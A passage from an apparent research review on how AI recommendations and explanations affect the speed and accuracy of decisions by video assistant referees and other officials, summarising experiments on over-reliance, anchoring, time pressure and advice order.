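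The 2026 alert comes closest to a call without a display, and it was fast. However, the system sends it only for clear offsides, which officials might have handled quickly with lines too. The three-minute delay in the Spain match shows why officials might want a picture. If the software has measured the wrong player, an official can spot the mistake in a drawing but not from the word "offside" alone.

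FIFA has also given VARs a display that provides evidence instead of a reason. At the 2026 World Cup, tracking data produced a 3D reconstruction of the whole match, which the VAR could use to check whether an attacker in an offside position was blocking the goalkeeper's view. Without it, a VAR has to work out the goalkeeper's line of sight from other camera angles. The display could shorten the search for evidence, but the VAR still has to judge whether the attacker interfered with play.

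### Decision times in experiments

Three recent experiments timed sleep technologists, headset users and trauma clinicians, but none compared a recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus a reason. The sleep technologists decided in about two seconds and saw no reasons. The clinicians saw supporting information but had about two minutes.

In *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025), 16 sleep technologists assigned a sleep stage to 30-second stretches of overnight recordings. In half of the sessions, a recommended stage appeared beside the signals. A label attributed it to either a person or an AI system, but every recommendation came from one human scorer, with some deliberate errors added. Some recordings were standard, and others came from simpler equipment that patients can fit themselves.

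The recommendations didn't make the technologists faster overall. On standard recordings the average time rose from 1.9 seconds without recommendations to 2.0 seconds with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. On the simpler recordings it rose from 2.0 to 2.1 seconds. When a recommendation was wrong, the average was 2.2 seconds on both kinds of recording.

In their discussion, Holm and colleagues nevertheless report that recommendations save 0.3 seconds, or about 13%, on standard recordings. They calculate that a technologist who needs two hours to score a night's sleep would need only about 103 minutes with recommendations. The 0.3 seconds appears to be the difference between the 2.2 seconds people took with wrong recommendations and the 1.9 seconds they took with right ones. Because this compares bad advice with good advice, rather than advice with no advice, it can't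 support the estimate that recommendations would save 17 minutes a night.

The same figures give a rough idea of how accurate such advice must be before it saves time. On standard recordings, where Holm and colleagues put the time without any recommendation at 2.0 seconds in this comparison, a right one saved 0.1 seconds and a wrong one cost 0.2. If a share a of the recommendations are right, the time saved and the time lost balance when

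0.1a = 0.2(1 − a), so a = 2/3.

The recommendations matched the technologists' majority verdict on about 68% of the standard recordings, almost exactly that share. The estimate is crude because the times are rounded to a tenth of a second, but it fits the lack of an overall gain.

Technologists probably took longer on wrong recommendations because they saw that the label didn't fit the signals and looked again. Looking again often wasn't enough to prevent a mistake, and wrong recommendations lowered accuracy from 85% to 82% on standard recordings and from 81% to 74% on less familiar ones. Right recommendations raised it to 91% and 88%, respectively.

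Where a display puts information also affects how quickly people respond. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people wearing augmented-reality headsets 20 seconds to choose among four coffee machines in a two-floor building. The best machine was the one that would provide a cup soonest, given the walk and the queue. In some trials the headset showed a flat map, and in others it showed an overlay that drew the machines and queues at their real positions, visible through the walls. In half of the trials, a simulated AI system also suggested a machine without giving a reason. Of every eight suggestions, five were for the best machine, two for a middling one and one for the worst.

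| | Flat map | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without suggestions | 11.76 s | 13.77 s |
| Average time with suggestions | 12.08 s | 13.03 s |
| Average time with suggestions, excluding initial search | 12.08 s | 11.23 s |
| Median accuracy with suggestions (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The overlay was slower because people had to turn their heads to find the machines, while the map showed all four at once. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated the times without the initial search, which they counted as over when the second machine came into view. By that measure, people with the overlay and a suggestion decided 0.85 seconds faster than people with the map and a suggestion. The raw times slightly understate how slow the overlay was, because the analysis left out trials in which people ran out of time, 38 with the overlay and 17 with the map.

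For an official, the raw time matters most, since a match doesn't stop while the referee looks for the right part of the picture. The adjusted time shows which part of the decision became shorter. In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants said that with the map they preferred to make up their own minds and then check the suggestion. With the overlay, people often started from the suggestion, and they accepted an average of 1.4 of the three poor suggestions in each block, against 0.7 with the map. So the overlay was faster at least partly because people formed less of an independent view. A marker drawn on a replay could have a similar effect on a referee, although a replay is much easier to search than a building.

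Trauma clinicians had longer to decide in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 816 decisions by 34 clinicians about whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A narrator described each case in 73 to 108 seconds, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after the narration ended to answer. They had either no AI support, a display that summarised the findings and highlighted abnormal ones, or the same display plus a recommendation at the end of the narration. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

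The type of support made no detectable difference to how long clinicians took to give a first or final answer. But the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support. The summary alone showed no clear benefit, with odds 1.26 times as high and a range of uncertainty from 0.79 to 1.98.

These results don't show that supporting information takes no time. The narration set the pace, and clinicians often answered while it was still running. In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Six seconds of reading would be about 5% of the average time allowed, and a study with 34 clinicians could miss a difference of that size. Mastrianni and colleagues describe research on AI support for time-critical decisions as limited.

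The clinicians may also have saved some time by reading while they listened. The five parts of latency add up only if an official does them one after another. A VAR watching a replay can't read a sentence without looking away from the tackle, but could listen to one. At an assumed speaking speed of 150 words a minute, a 25-word reason would take 10 seconds to hear instead of 6 to read, but the VAR could watch the ankle meanwhile. However, the VAR would then hear the system's reason before forming a view of the tackle, and might start from that reason, as the people with the overlay often started from the suggestion.

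## Relying on AI advice when time is short

An official who hears the system's answer before forming a view needs time to move away from it, so a deadline could change which call they make as well as how fast they make it. Most researchers have expected people to follow AI advice more when they are rushed. In several experiments participants did, but in another, people with less time to reconsider followed it less. Participants in these experiments solved puzzles on a screen, read X-rays and tissue images, or made simulated military decisions, and none of them judged sport.

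### Why a deadline should raise reliance

A person in a hurry gathers less evidence of their own, so it can be sensible for them to lean on someone else's. Suppose a VAR has to choose between a yellow card and no card for the tackle on the winger's ankle. The system recommends a yellow card, and its recommendations are right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Each camera angle, watched alone, points to the right call 70% of the time, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. If the VAR has time for only one angle, and it suggests no card, the recommendation is still the better bet. If there is time for a second angle and it also suggests no card, the two angles together count against the recommendation by

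(0.7 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1.

That outweighs 4 to 1, so the VAR should now reject the advice. The calculation assumes that the two angles go wrong independently, but neighbouring cameras often share a blind spot, so a real VAR would probably need more than two angles.

In this example the deadline raises reliance even though the VAR reasons correctly throughout. Anchoring, the pull of the first answer people see on their final answer, is a separate effect. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats an AI system's answer as an anchor and draws on older work in psychology to explain why people stay close to it. They start from the anchor and adjust, but adjusting takes effort, and they tend to stop as soon as they reach an answer that seems plausible. Some psychologists regard this as a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. Whether or not it is reasonable, people with less time can be expected to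 stop adjusting sooner.

If the system recommends a yellow card for the tackle when the right call is red, a VAR who starts from that recommendation asks whether a yellow is defensible, finds that it is, and stops before asking whether a red would be better. Starting from the footage removes that early stopping point.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* reports an experiment in which people had different amounts of time to predict students' performance with AI help. Those with more time moved further from the AI's answer and made more use of their own knowledge.

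### Treating aliens against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people recruited online to act as doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, participants saw a list of symptoms and a set of rules and had to choose one medicine.

One alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. According to its rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and an alien with low blood pressure, a migraine, thirst and bloating can take tranquilizers. Tranquilizers account for four of the five symptoms. Vitamins are also correct under the rules, but they account for only three. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for a correct but second-best one and 0 for a wrong one.

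The simulated AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Someone who always followed it would have scored an average of 0.70. Every recommendation came with a one-line explanation, such as "tranquilizers, because the alien has low blood pressure".

Some participants saw no advice, some saw it before deciding, and some saw it after making a first decision. A fourth group got a random mixture. Swaroop and colleagues put two clocks on the screen to create time pressure. One counted down the whole session, and the other showed a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider when advice came after the first decision. The second clock turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, but participants could still answer after that. Video review is a little similar, because officials feel pressure from a waiting stadium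 but have no deadline that cuts them off.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. Swaroop and colleagues count accepting either wrong or second-best advice as over-reliance. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after the clocks were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. So in the second experiment, each of 316 people worked a single 20-minute session, either with or without the clocks.

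| | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance | Share of all decisions that followed imperfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no clock | 0.66 | 86 | – | – |
| No advice, clock | 0.51 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first, no clock | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 16% |
| Advice first, clock | 0.74 | 41 | 59% | 24% |
| Decision first, no clock | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 14% |
| Decision first, clock | 0.76 | 55 | 44% | 18% |

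The last column gives over-reliance as the number of decisions in every 100 in which people followed imperfect advice. Four in ten recommendations were imperfect, so an over-reliance of 59% means 0.59 × 40 ≈ 24 such decisions.

When people saw the AI's advice first, time pressure nearly halved the time they spent on each alien and raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.03. Accuracy fell so little partly because second-best advice still earned half a point. People under time pressure also had good reason to rely on the AI, because they scored 0.51 working alone and would have scored 0.70 by agreeing with all its advice. They accepted more of its errors, but also a good deal of correct advice that they would not have matched alone.

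The advice cannot have caused the whole rise, because even without it, a hurried person who takes the first medicine that fits the rules will sometimes pick the same second-best medicine as the system.

Whether advice first or decision first was better depends on how much speed matters. In 20 minutes, someone taking 41 seconds per alien with advice first would treat about 29 and score roughly 22 points, while someone taking 55 seconds with decision first would treat about 22 and score roughly 17. Advice first therefore looks like the better design for an emergency department with a queue. A video assistant referee has only one tackle to judge, and finishing 14 seconds sooner doesn't let them judge another, so accepting wrong advice matters more relative to the time saved.

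Swaroop and colleagues can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recommendations, because everyone who saw a recommendation also saw its reason. They raise this question and leave it for later work. The reasons were unusually easy to check. A participant could confirm in a few seconds that brain fog leads to low blood pressure, so a wrong medicine was fairly easy to catch. But the explanation didn't help the participant work through the alternatives to find out whether the medicine was the best one. An explanation of this kind could even make second-best advice more persuasive. Similarly, an explanation that a player's studs hit an opponent's ankle may be true and may justify a foul without showing whether the card should be yellow or red.

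### People who lean on the advice

Averages hide large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants at the median into those who over-relied more and those who over-relied less. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, both with and without time pressure. This suggests that the tendency to lean on the advice was fairly stable, at least over 20 minutes of one task. It doesn't show that people come in two distinct types, because a median split always produces two groups.

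The half of participants who over-relied less scored higher than both the system alone and people without advice, while the other half didn't reliably beat the system. This difference partly follows from the definition of over-reliance, since accepting wrong answers lowers a score. Swaroop and colleagues therefore also sorted people by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes and compared their accuracy in the last ten, and the difference remained. Personality questionnaires were little use for predicting which group someone would be in.

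Each participant in the mixed group sometimes saw the AI's advice first and sometimes had to decide before seeing it. On hard puzzles under time pressure, participants who over-relied on the AI scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they decided first. Hard puzzles looked like easy ones, but the best medicine used fewer symptoms, so participants had to check more alternatives to be sure of it. On easy puzzles, deciding first slowed the over-reliers without improving their scores. Participants who relied on the AI less did about as well either way and finished sooner when they saw the advice first.

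Swaroop and colleagues' analysis would suggest asking some officials to commit to a call before they see the advice, but only on hard incidents. They did the analysis after the fact on a fraction of their data and present it as exploratory. The approach would also require knowing in advance which incidents are hard. A league could use training clips with known answers to learn which of its VARs lean on advice, much as the researchers did with the first ten minutes of their study.

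People in the mixed group, who got advice-first recommendations only now and then, over-relied on them more than people who got them with every alien when there was no time pressure. Under time pressure the difference disappeared, probably because people were already relying heavily on the advice. If the same holds for officials, occasional alerts from a system that is usually silent may get more deference than a constant stream of recommendations, at least in an unhurried review.

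### When less time means less reliance

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found nearly the opposite. Their participants first answered a spatial reasoning problem or estimated a count, then saw the AI system's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers limited the time for each step separately.

A tighter time limit on the final decision usually made people less likely to follow the AI's suggestion. A tighter limit on the first look had effects that varied by task. Participants generally stuck to their first answers.

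The two results fit together if a deadline strengthens whichever answer came first. Take a gymnastics judge whose own view of a routine is an execution score of 8.2, while the system proposes 8.6. Suppose that in time *t* the judge covers a share *g(t)* of the distance from the first answer to the second, and that this share grows with time. Then the weight on the system's answer is

1 − *g(t)* with advice first, and *g(t)* with decision first.

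If the judge has plenty of time and *g* is 0.5, the final score is 8.4 in either order. If the judge has to hurry and *g* falls to 0.25, the final score is 8.5 when the advice comes first and 8.3 when the judge decides first. Time pressure therefore moves the score towards the system's when the advice comes first and away from it when the judge decides first.

The rule doesn't explain every result. In the second alien experiment, time pressure also raised over-reliance when people made their own decision first, from 36% to 44%, where the rule predicts a fall. Swaroop and colleagues call the increase marginal. Their time limit applied to both steps, though, and people who rushed their first answer may have held it less firmly or may already have chosen the second-best medicine. Cao and colleagues could separate the steps, and their result for the first one was less clear. So a deadline could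 push officials towards the system's advice if it rushes them before they have a firm view, but is likely to leave their view unchanged if it comes later.

Relying less on AI advice is not always an improvement, because an official with three seconds to reconsider will ignore good advice along with bad, which raises under-reliance. Long explanations also use up time. If a VAR has ten seconds to reconsider a call and spends six reading a 25-word reason, four are left for comparing it with the footage. The evidence from Cao and colleagues suggests that this VAR would be more likely to keep the original call, however good the reason was, but none of these experiments tested that prediction.

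### Pathologists with ten seconds

Pathologists routinely estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, which laboratories use to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained people, 25 of them pathologists, make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later the participants judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round they had a ten-second countdown.

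To measure the pull of the advice, Rosbach and colleagues compared each person's final estimate with their own earlier one:

weight on advice = |final − own| ÷ (|final − own| + |final − advice|).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the system, and 1 means they adopted its figure. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 60. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same averages, 0.49 and 0.55, for the same number of decisions, 560, so it probably describes the same data and isn't independent confirmation.

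The effect is small in practice. If a pathologist working alone estimates 20% and the system estimates 40%, a weight of 0.48 on the system's estimate gives a final estimate of 29.6%, and a weight of 0.54 gives 30.8%.

It may be smaller still, because people do not repeat their own estimates exactly. A pathologist who said 20% in the first round might say 25% two weeks later even without the system. If the system's figure were 40%, the formula would give a weight of 5 ÷ (5 + 15) = 0.25, although the advice had no influence. Estimates made in a hurry are probably noisier, which would raise the measured weight under the countdown. A group that repeated the task without AI help would have shown how much of the weight was noise.

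Serious mistakes were no more common with the countdown than without it. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which a person was first on the correct side of a 25% threshold, then crossed to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. This happened in 38 of 560 decisions (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such errors worse but not more frequent. With only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, the difference in error size could well be chance.

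Despite these errors, the system's help improved accuracy overall. Working alone, participants missed the true figure by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the system's help, they missed by an average of 11.7 and 12.2. As with the alien doctors, relying more on the system in a hurry seems to have reduced the accuracy people lost by hurrying.

The pathologists, too, always saw explanations with the advice. The screen marked the cells the system had detected and showed example images meant to explain its reasoning. Rosbach and colleagues think these may have increased trust and therefore reliance, but they did not test a version without them.

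### Radiologists, and the order of advice

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared showing experts AI advice before and after they made their own judgments, with no deadline. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI system's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. The system gave a confidence figure for every finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle, but it gave no reasons.

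When the system flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the advice first reported it 71% of the time, against 65% for those who decided first. The effect of the flag itself is clearest near the cut-off. Findings at 60% to 65% confidence were marked with a triangle and those at 55% to 59% were not, though their estimated likelihoods were almost the same. Among radiologists who saw the advice first, the share reporting the finding rose from 20% without a triangle to 48% with one. Among those who decided first, it rose from 25% to 40%.

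The radiologists who made their own diagnosis first rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only 5% of those on which they and the system had disagreed. Cao and colleagues saw people stick to their first answers under time pressure, and these radiologists did the same with no time limit.

Radiologists diagnosed about equally well whether they decided before seeing the AI's advice (90% accuracy) or saw the advice first (91%). On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who saw the advice first did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. They accepted 41% of the system's false alarms, against 36% for those who decided first, but with only 19 participants this difference could be due to chance. Both groups took about three minutes per image on average, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected deciding first to take longer.

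The time result differs from the alien experiment, where people under time pressure took 14 seconds longer when they decided before seeing the AI's advice. An unhurried radiologist who sees the advice first may spend as long weighing it as a colleague spends forming a view and then glancing at the advice. People under time pressure who see the advice first can skip the weighing.

Anchoring was also weaker where a mistake could endanger the animal. For findings that need immediate care, the group that saw the advice first reported 67% of flagged findings, and the group that decided first reported 65%. For other findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more of their own effort into the critical findings. They noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it is tentative and needs further testing.

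### Four seconds to decide

Few researchers have tested deadlines as short as a referee's. The closest is a military experiment by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. Thirty-six cadets and officers from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels acted as drone operators and had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. Some scenarios were clear-cut, and others required weighing a military advantage against a risk to civilians. In half of the experiment, an AI system made a recommendation after the participant had read the scenario.

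Salatino and colleagues expected people with 4 seconds to follow the system more. They report that the scenario affected how often people attacked, but the deadline and the advice did not. Participants attacked in 96% of the clear cases for attacking, 2% of the clear cases against and 60% of the difficult ones. The deadline could still have affected reliance. If the advice was sometimes to attack and sometimes to hold back, people could have followed it much more often without changing the total number of attacks. To show whether this happened, the researchers would have needed to report how often people accepted wrong recommendations.

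People did, however, feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating fell from 75 without AI advice to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4. These changes are small, but referees make calls in public and have to answer for them, so a system that made them feel less responsible could matter even if their calls stayed the same.

Salatino and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with short deadlines. In a luggage-screening task by Rieger and Manzey, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray and agreed with many of the system's wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is critical. Both accounts may be right, since a person can reject more advice overall and still accept a lot of the wrong advice. In the other experiment, by Tatasciore and Loft, people assigned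 uncrewed vehicles to missions and noticed fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

### Deadlines and the kind of explanation

In the alien and pathology experiments, all the hurried participants who saw reasons saw the same kind. Testing whether explanations still work in a hurry requires varying both the deadline and the explanation, as researchers did in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Online workers judged whether a review was genuine, then saw AI advice and could change their answer. Some saw only the advice, some saw it with the most influential words highlighted, and some saw a written reason from a language model. Workers had 30 seconds in one condition and could lose part of a bonus for mistakes in another.

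The researchers counted how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. Written reasons improved both rates when there was no deadline, but not under the 30-second limit. Highlighted words made people less likely to take correct advice even without a deadline, and under the limit, people who saw them did worse on both measures.

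The researchers attribute this to anxious people relying on the system, and one participant did describe going along with it when the clock was running. But heavier reliance alone would have led people to accept more of the right advice as well as more of the wrong. With either kind of explanation, they accepted less of the right advice and abandoned more of their own right answers, so they had become worse at telling good advice from bad. This is more damaging than heavier reliance, because explanations are meant to help people tell the two apart.

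The workers also didn't use all the time they had. They averaged about 20 seconds with the 30-second limit and about 30 seconds without it. The threat of losing money slowed them down. They spent 40% longer on the first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Referees face both pressures at once, with a crowd that wants the game restarted and a serious penalty for getting the call wrong, and it's not obvious which would affect their pace more.

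Most people were close to guessing on this task, and a generic reason such as "it overly praises the hotel" gave them little to check. A referee with a replay could check a reason about the point of contact much more easily. The experiment is still the most direct evidence here that reasons which help people with enough time may not help them under time pressure.

### What carries over to referees

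The first answer seems likely to influence match officials too, because it influenced trained radiologists and pathologists judging images in their own field, which is closer to a VAR's work than solving logic puzzles is. IFAB's rule that the referee decides before any review should therefore protect the referee's call from the system's influence. It should also make the referee slower to give up a call when the system is right and the call is wrong.

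A VAR reviews a call the referee has already made, so an AI recommendation would act as a second anchor. If the system and the referee make the same mistake, both pull the VAR towards it. If they disagree, the VAR might look more closely. None of these experiments included people who had to weigh a colleague's call and a machine's advice together.

Experience probably weakens the effect. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and the weight participants gave the advice fell by 0.06 with each step up, as much as the ten-second countdown added. *Deciding Fast and Slow* also found that people who knew more about the task could move away from a system's answer more easily. An international referee may therefore resist a poor recommendation better than someone treating imaginary aliens in an experiment, but may also reject more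 good ones.

The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. The participants playing doctors to aliens had every fact they needed in writing and nothing at stake beyond a three-dollar bonus. Under time pressure they took 41 to 55 seconds per decision, which is close to the average VAR check at Euro 2024, but a VAR spends that time searching footage, not applying rules. There is no comparable evidence for a referee who must blow the whistle two seconds after a tackle, since even the cadets had four seconds.

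Whether to rely on AI advice depends mostly on how good the system is. Relying on the alien system made sense because it did better than hurried people working alone. Relying on an offside system that sends alerts only for clear cases probably makes even more sense, and an assistant referee who follows it without thinking will seldom be wrong. For fouls, however, SoccerRef-Agents, the system that cites the Laws, chose the right sanction for only 40% of clips. If officials accepted 59% of such a system's wrong recommendations, they would follow wrong advice in about 35 of every 100 decisions. They would probably come to trust it less, but only after seeing enough incidents with known answers to notice how often it was wrong.

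A league can estimate how much longer checks would take if officials had to decide before seeing the AI's advice. VARs checked about 4.4 incidents per match in the 13-country video review data. If deciding first took 14 seconds longer per check, as it did in the alien-doctor experiment, it would add about a minute of checking to each match, some of it while play continued. If it also cut the share of decisions that followed imperfect advice from 24% to 18%, it would prevent about one such decision every four matches.

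## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Officials are less swayed by wrong advice if they decide before seeing it, but this takes time. An explanation might protect them in less time if it let them see that the advice was wrong. Researchers who have tested this disagree. Some argue that explanations make advice more persuasive, so people accept more of it whether it is right or wrong. Others argue that people check advice when checking is easy, and that a good explanation makes it easier. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from paid online workers doing everyday judgments or puzzles, and none comes from referees.

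### Explanations as persuasion

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, but they used AI systems that were far more accurate than the people. In one test on fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI system 87%. Anything that made people agree with such a system would raise their accuracy, even if they agreed without thinking.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing examples on which the AI system and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two, workers judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

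Some workers saw the system's recommendation and a confidence figure, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommendation. For logic questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences for the recommended answer. Adding explanations made no reliable difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, workers were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence figure, and 88% with highlights as well.

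That flat average hid two opposite changes. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the advice was right and lower it when the advice was wrong. If an explanation adds *x* points of accuracy on right advice and takes away *y* points on wrong advice, and a share *r* of the advice is right, the net change is

*rx* − (1 − *r*)*y*.

When the advice is right 84% of the time, a 1-point gain in accuracy on right advice cancels a loss of just over 5 points on wrong advice. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same while people become much worse at catching errors. With a foul system that is right only 40% of the time, a 1-point gain would cancel a loss of only about 0.7 points, so a larger loss on wrong advice would lower average accuracy.

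The exception was book reviews, where highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the advice was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the system got wrong, so workers may have learned to discount its advice.

The logic questions were a hard test for explanations. The researchers wrote an argument for every possible answer and matched the arguments in tone and length, so workers who received wrong advice also received a good argument for it. Language models that explain foul calls can put officials in the same position, because they can write as fluently for a wrong call as for a right one.

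### Checking when it is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the advice without checking.

In one study, participants had to choose the correct exit from a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time suggested one, and some participants also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

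In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance on the small and medium mazes, but lowered it on the large ones. The researchers estimate the difference on the large mazes at 1.74, apparently in log odds, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong exit about *e*^1.74 ≈ 5.7 times as high without the route, with an uncertainty range of about 2.4 to 16 times. A small maze takes little more effort to solve than to check, but tracing a coloured line through a large one is much easier than searching it.

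The second study gave people the same information in a harder form. Instead of a coloured line, they read directions such as "left, up, right" and had to map them onto the maze. The odds of over-reliance were about five times as high with these directions as with the highlighted route. Compared with a bare recommendation, the directions neither reduced nor increased over-reliance. The lack of an increase counts against the idea that any explanation persuades people just by being there.

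In another study with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent. Finally, 76 people put a money value on the explanations, and they valued them more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

The mazes were an ideal case for explanations because every wrong route contained a visible error. Bansal and colleagues' highlights did not expose errors this way. A highlighted phrase can be positive in a review that is negative overall, so a worker who wanted to check the recommendation had to do the whole task of reading the review. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

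### When an explanation is worth checking

The maze results suggest that an explanation helps an official reject wrong advice only if checking it takes less time than judging alone, can be done in the time available, and gives a different result when the advice is wrong than when it is right.

The third condition can be put in numbers. Suppose a VAR checks an explanation against the footage, and it fails the check for a share *h* of wrong recommendations and a share *f* of right ones. If the odds that a recommendation is right were *O* before the check, then afterwards they are

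*O* × (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *h*) if the explanation passes, and *O* × *f* ÷ *h* if it fails.

If a system is right 80% of the time, the odds *O* that a given call is right are 4 to 1. If explanations fail the check for 75% of wrong calls and 10% of right ones, a pass raises the odds to 14.4 to 1. A failure lowers them to about 0.5 to 1, so the VAR should drop the recommendation. If explanations fail equally often for right and wrong calls, the odds stay at 4 to 1 whether the explanation passes or fails, and checking wastes time.

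An offside line in the video room meets all three conditions when the error is large. Officials can check the selected pass and the drawn line in a few seconds, much faster than they could place the line themselves. If the software has picked the wrong player or the wrong moment, they can see that the line starts from the wrong body or that the ball is still at the passer's foot. A line that is off by 3 centimetres looks the same as a correct one, so the check won't catch it.

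A written reason for a foul works less well. It fails the second condition for a referee who whistles within two seconds. The VAR must read the reason and then watch the clip again to check whether it is true. As in the earlier example of a 25-word reason, this is quicker than judging alone only if the reason names a useful camera.

The content of the explanation also matters. A VAR can check "The sole of the boot struck the ankle" against the replay, but "The challenge was reckless" only restates the judgment that the VAR has to make.

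Conflicting explanations can also help people notice an error. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI support for judging tutors' feedback, cites earlier work in which people were more likely to question an AI system when its visual and written explanations disagreed. The explanations misled people more when both were wrong in the same direction.

X-VARS's written answer and its classifier gave different severities in about a quarter of clips. If its published accuracy figures all come from the same clips, the classifier was right 59% to 68% of the time when the two matched, and at most 29% when they didn't. A VAR could notice a mismatch in a second or two, without judging the reasoning, and would then have good reason to review the footage afresh.

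### Easy and difficult decisions

An experiment on identifying people's professions seems at first to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI system's prediction appeared above the text. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the prediction.

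The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular of the five answers, the difficulty is

1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8,

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people are guessing. A biography on which 84% agreed would score 0.2, and one on which half agreed would score about 0.63.

Highlights made people less likely to accept wrong predictions on easy biographies. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who had expected no effect on easy decisions. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people accepted slightly more wrong predictions with highlights than without. The evidence for the overall pattern is moderate, because the differences were not statistically significant when the researchers compared easy, medium and hard biographies separately. People with AI advice chose the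 wrong profession more often than people without it, whether or not they saw highlights.

In the maze tasks, explanations helped only when the task was difficult. This is consistent with the biography result because the two kinds of task are difficult in different ways. A large maze takes effort to check, but a person who traces the route knows for certain whether it crosses a wall. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but the reader has no firm view of the right answer and so can't tell whether the highlighted words support it.

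An offside decision is like the maze, because it takes time to work out by hand but the answer is a matter of fact. A borderline tackle is more like the ambiguous biography. If half of referees would give a yellow card and the rest would split between the three other sanctions, the same formula adapted to four options gives a difficulty of 0.67, which is above the level that Zhang and colleagues classed as hard. Highlights on the ankle are therefore least likely to help with the tackles where a referee most wants help.

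### Prices and pass marks

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to separate the good and bad effects of the same explanation. In March 2025 they had 200 people decide whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People could change their answer after comparing it with an AI recommendation. About half also saw which features of the car, such as its mileage, had pushed the system's estimate up or down. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the system was right only half the time.

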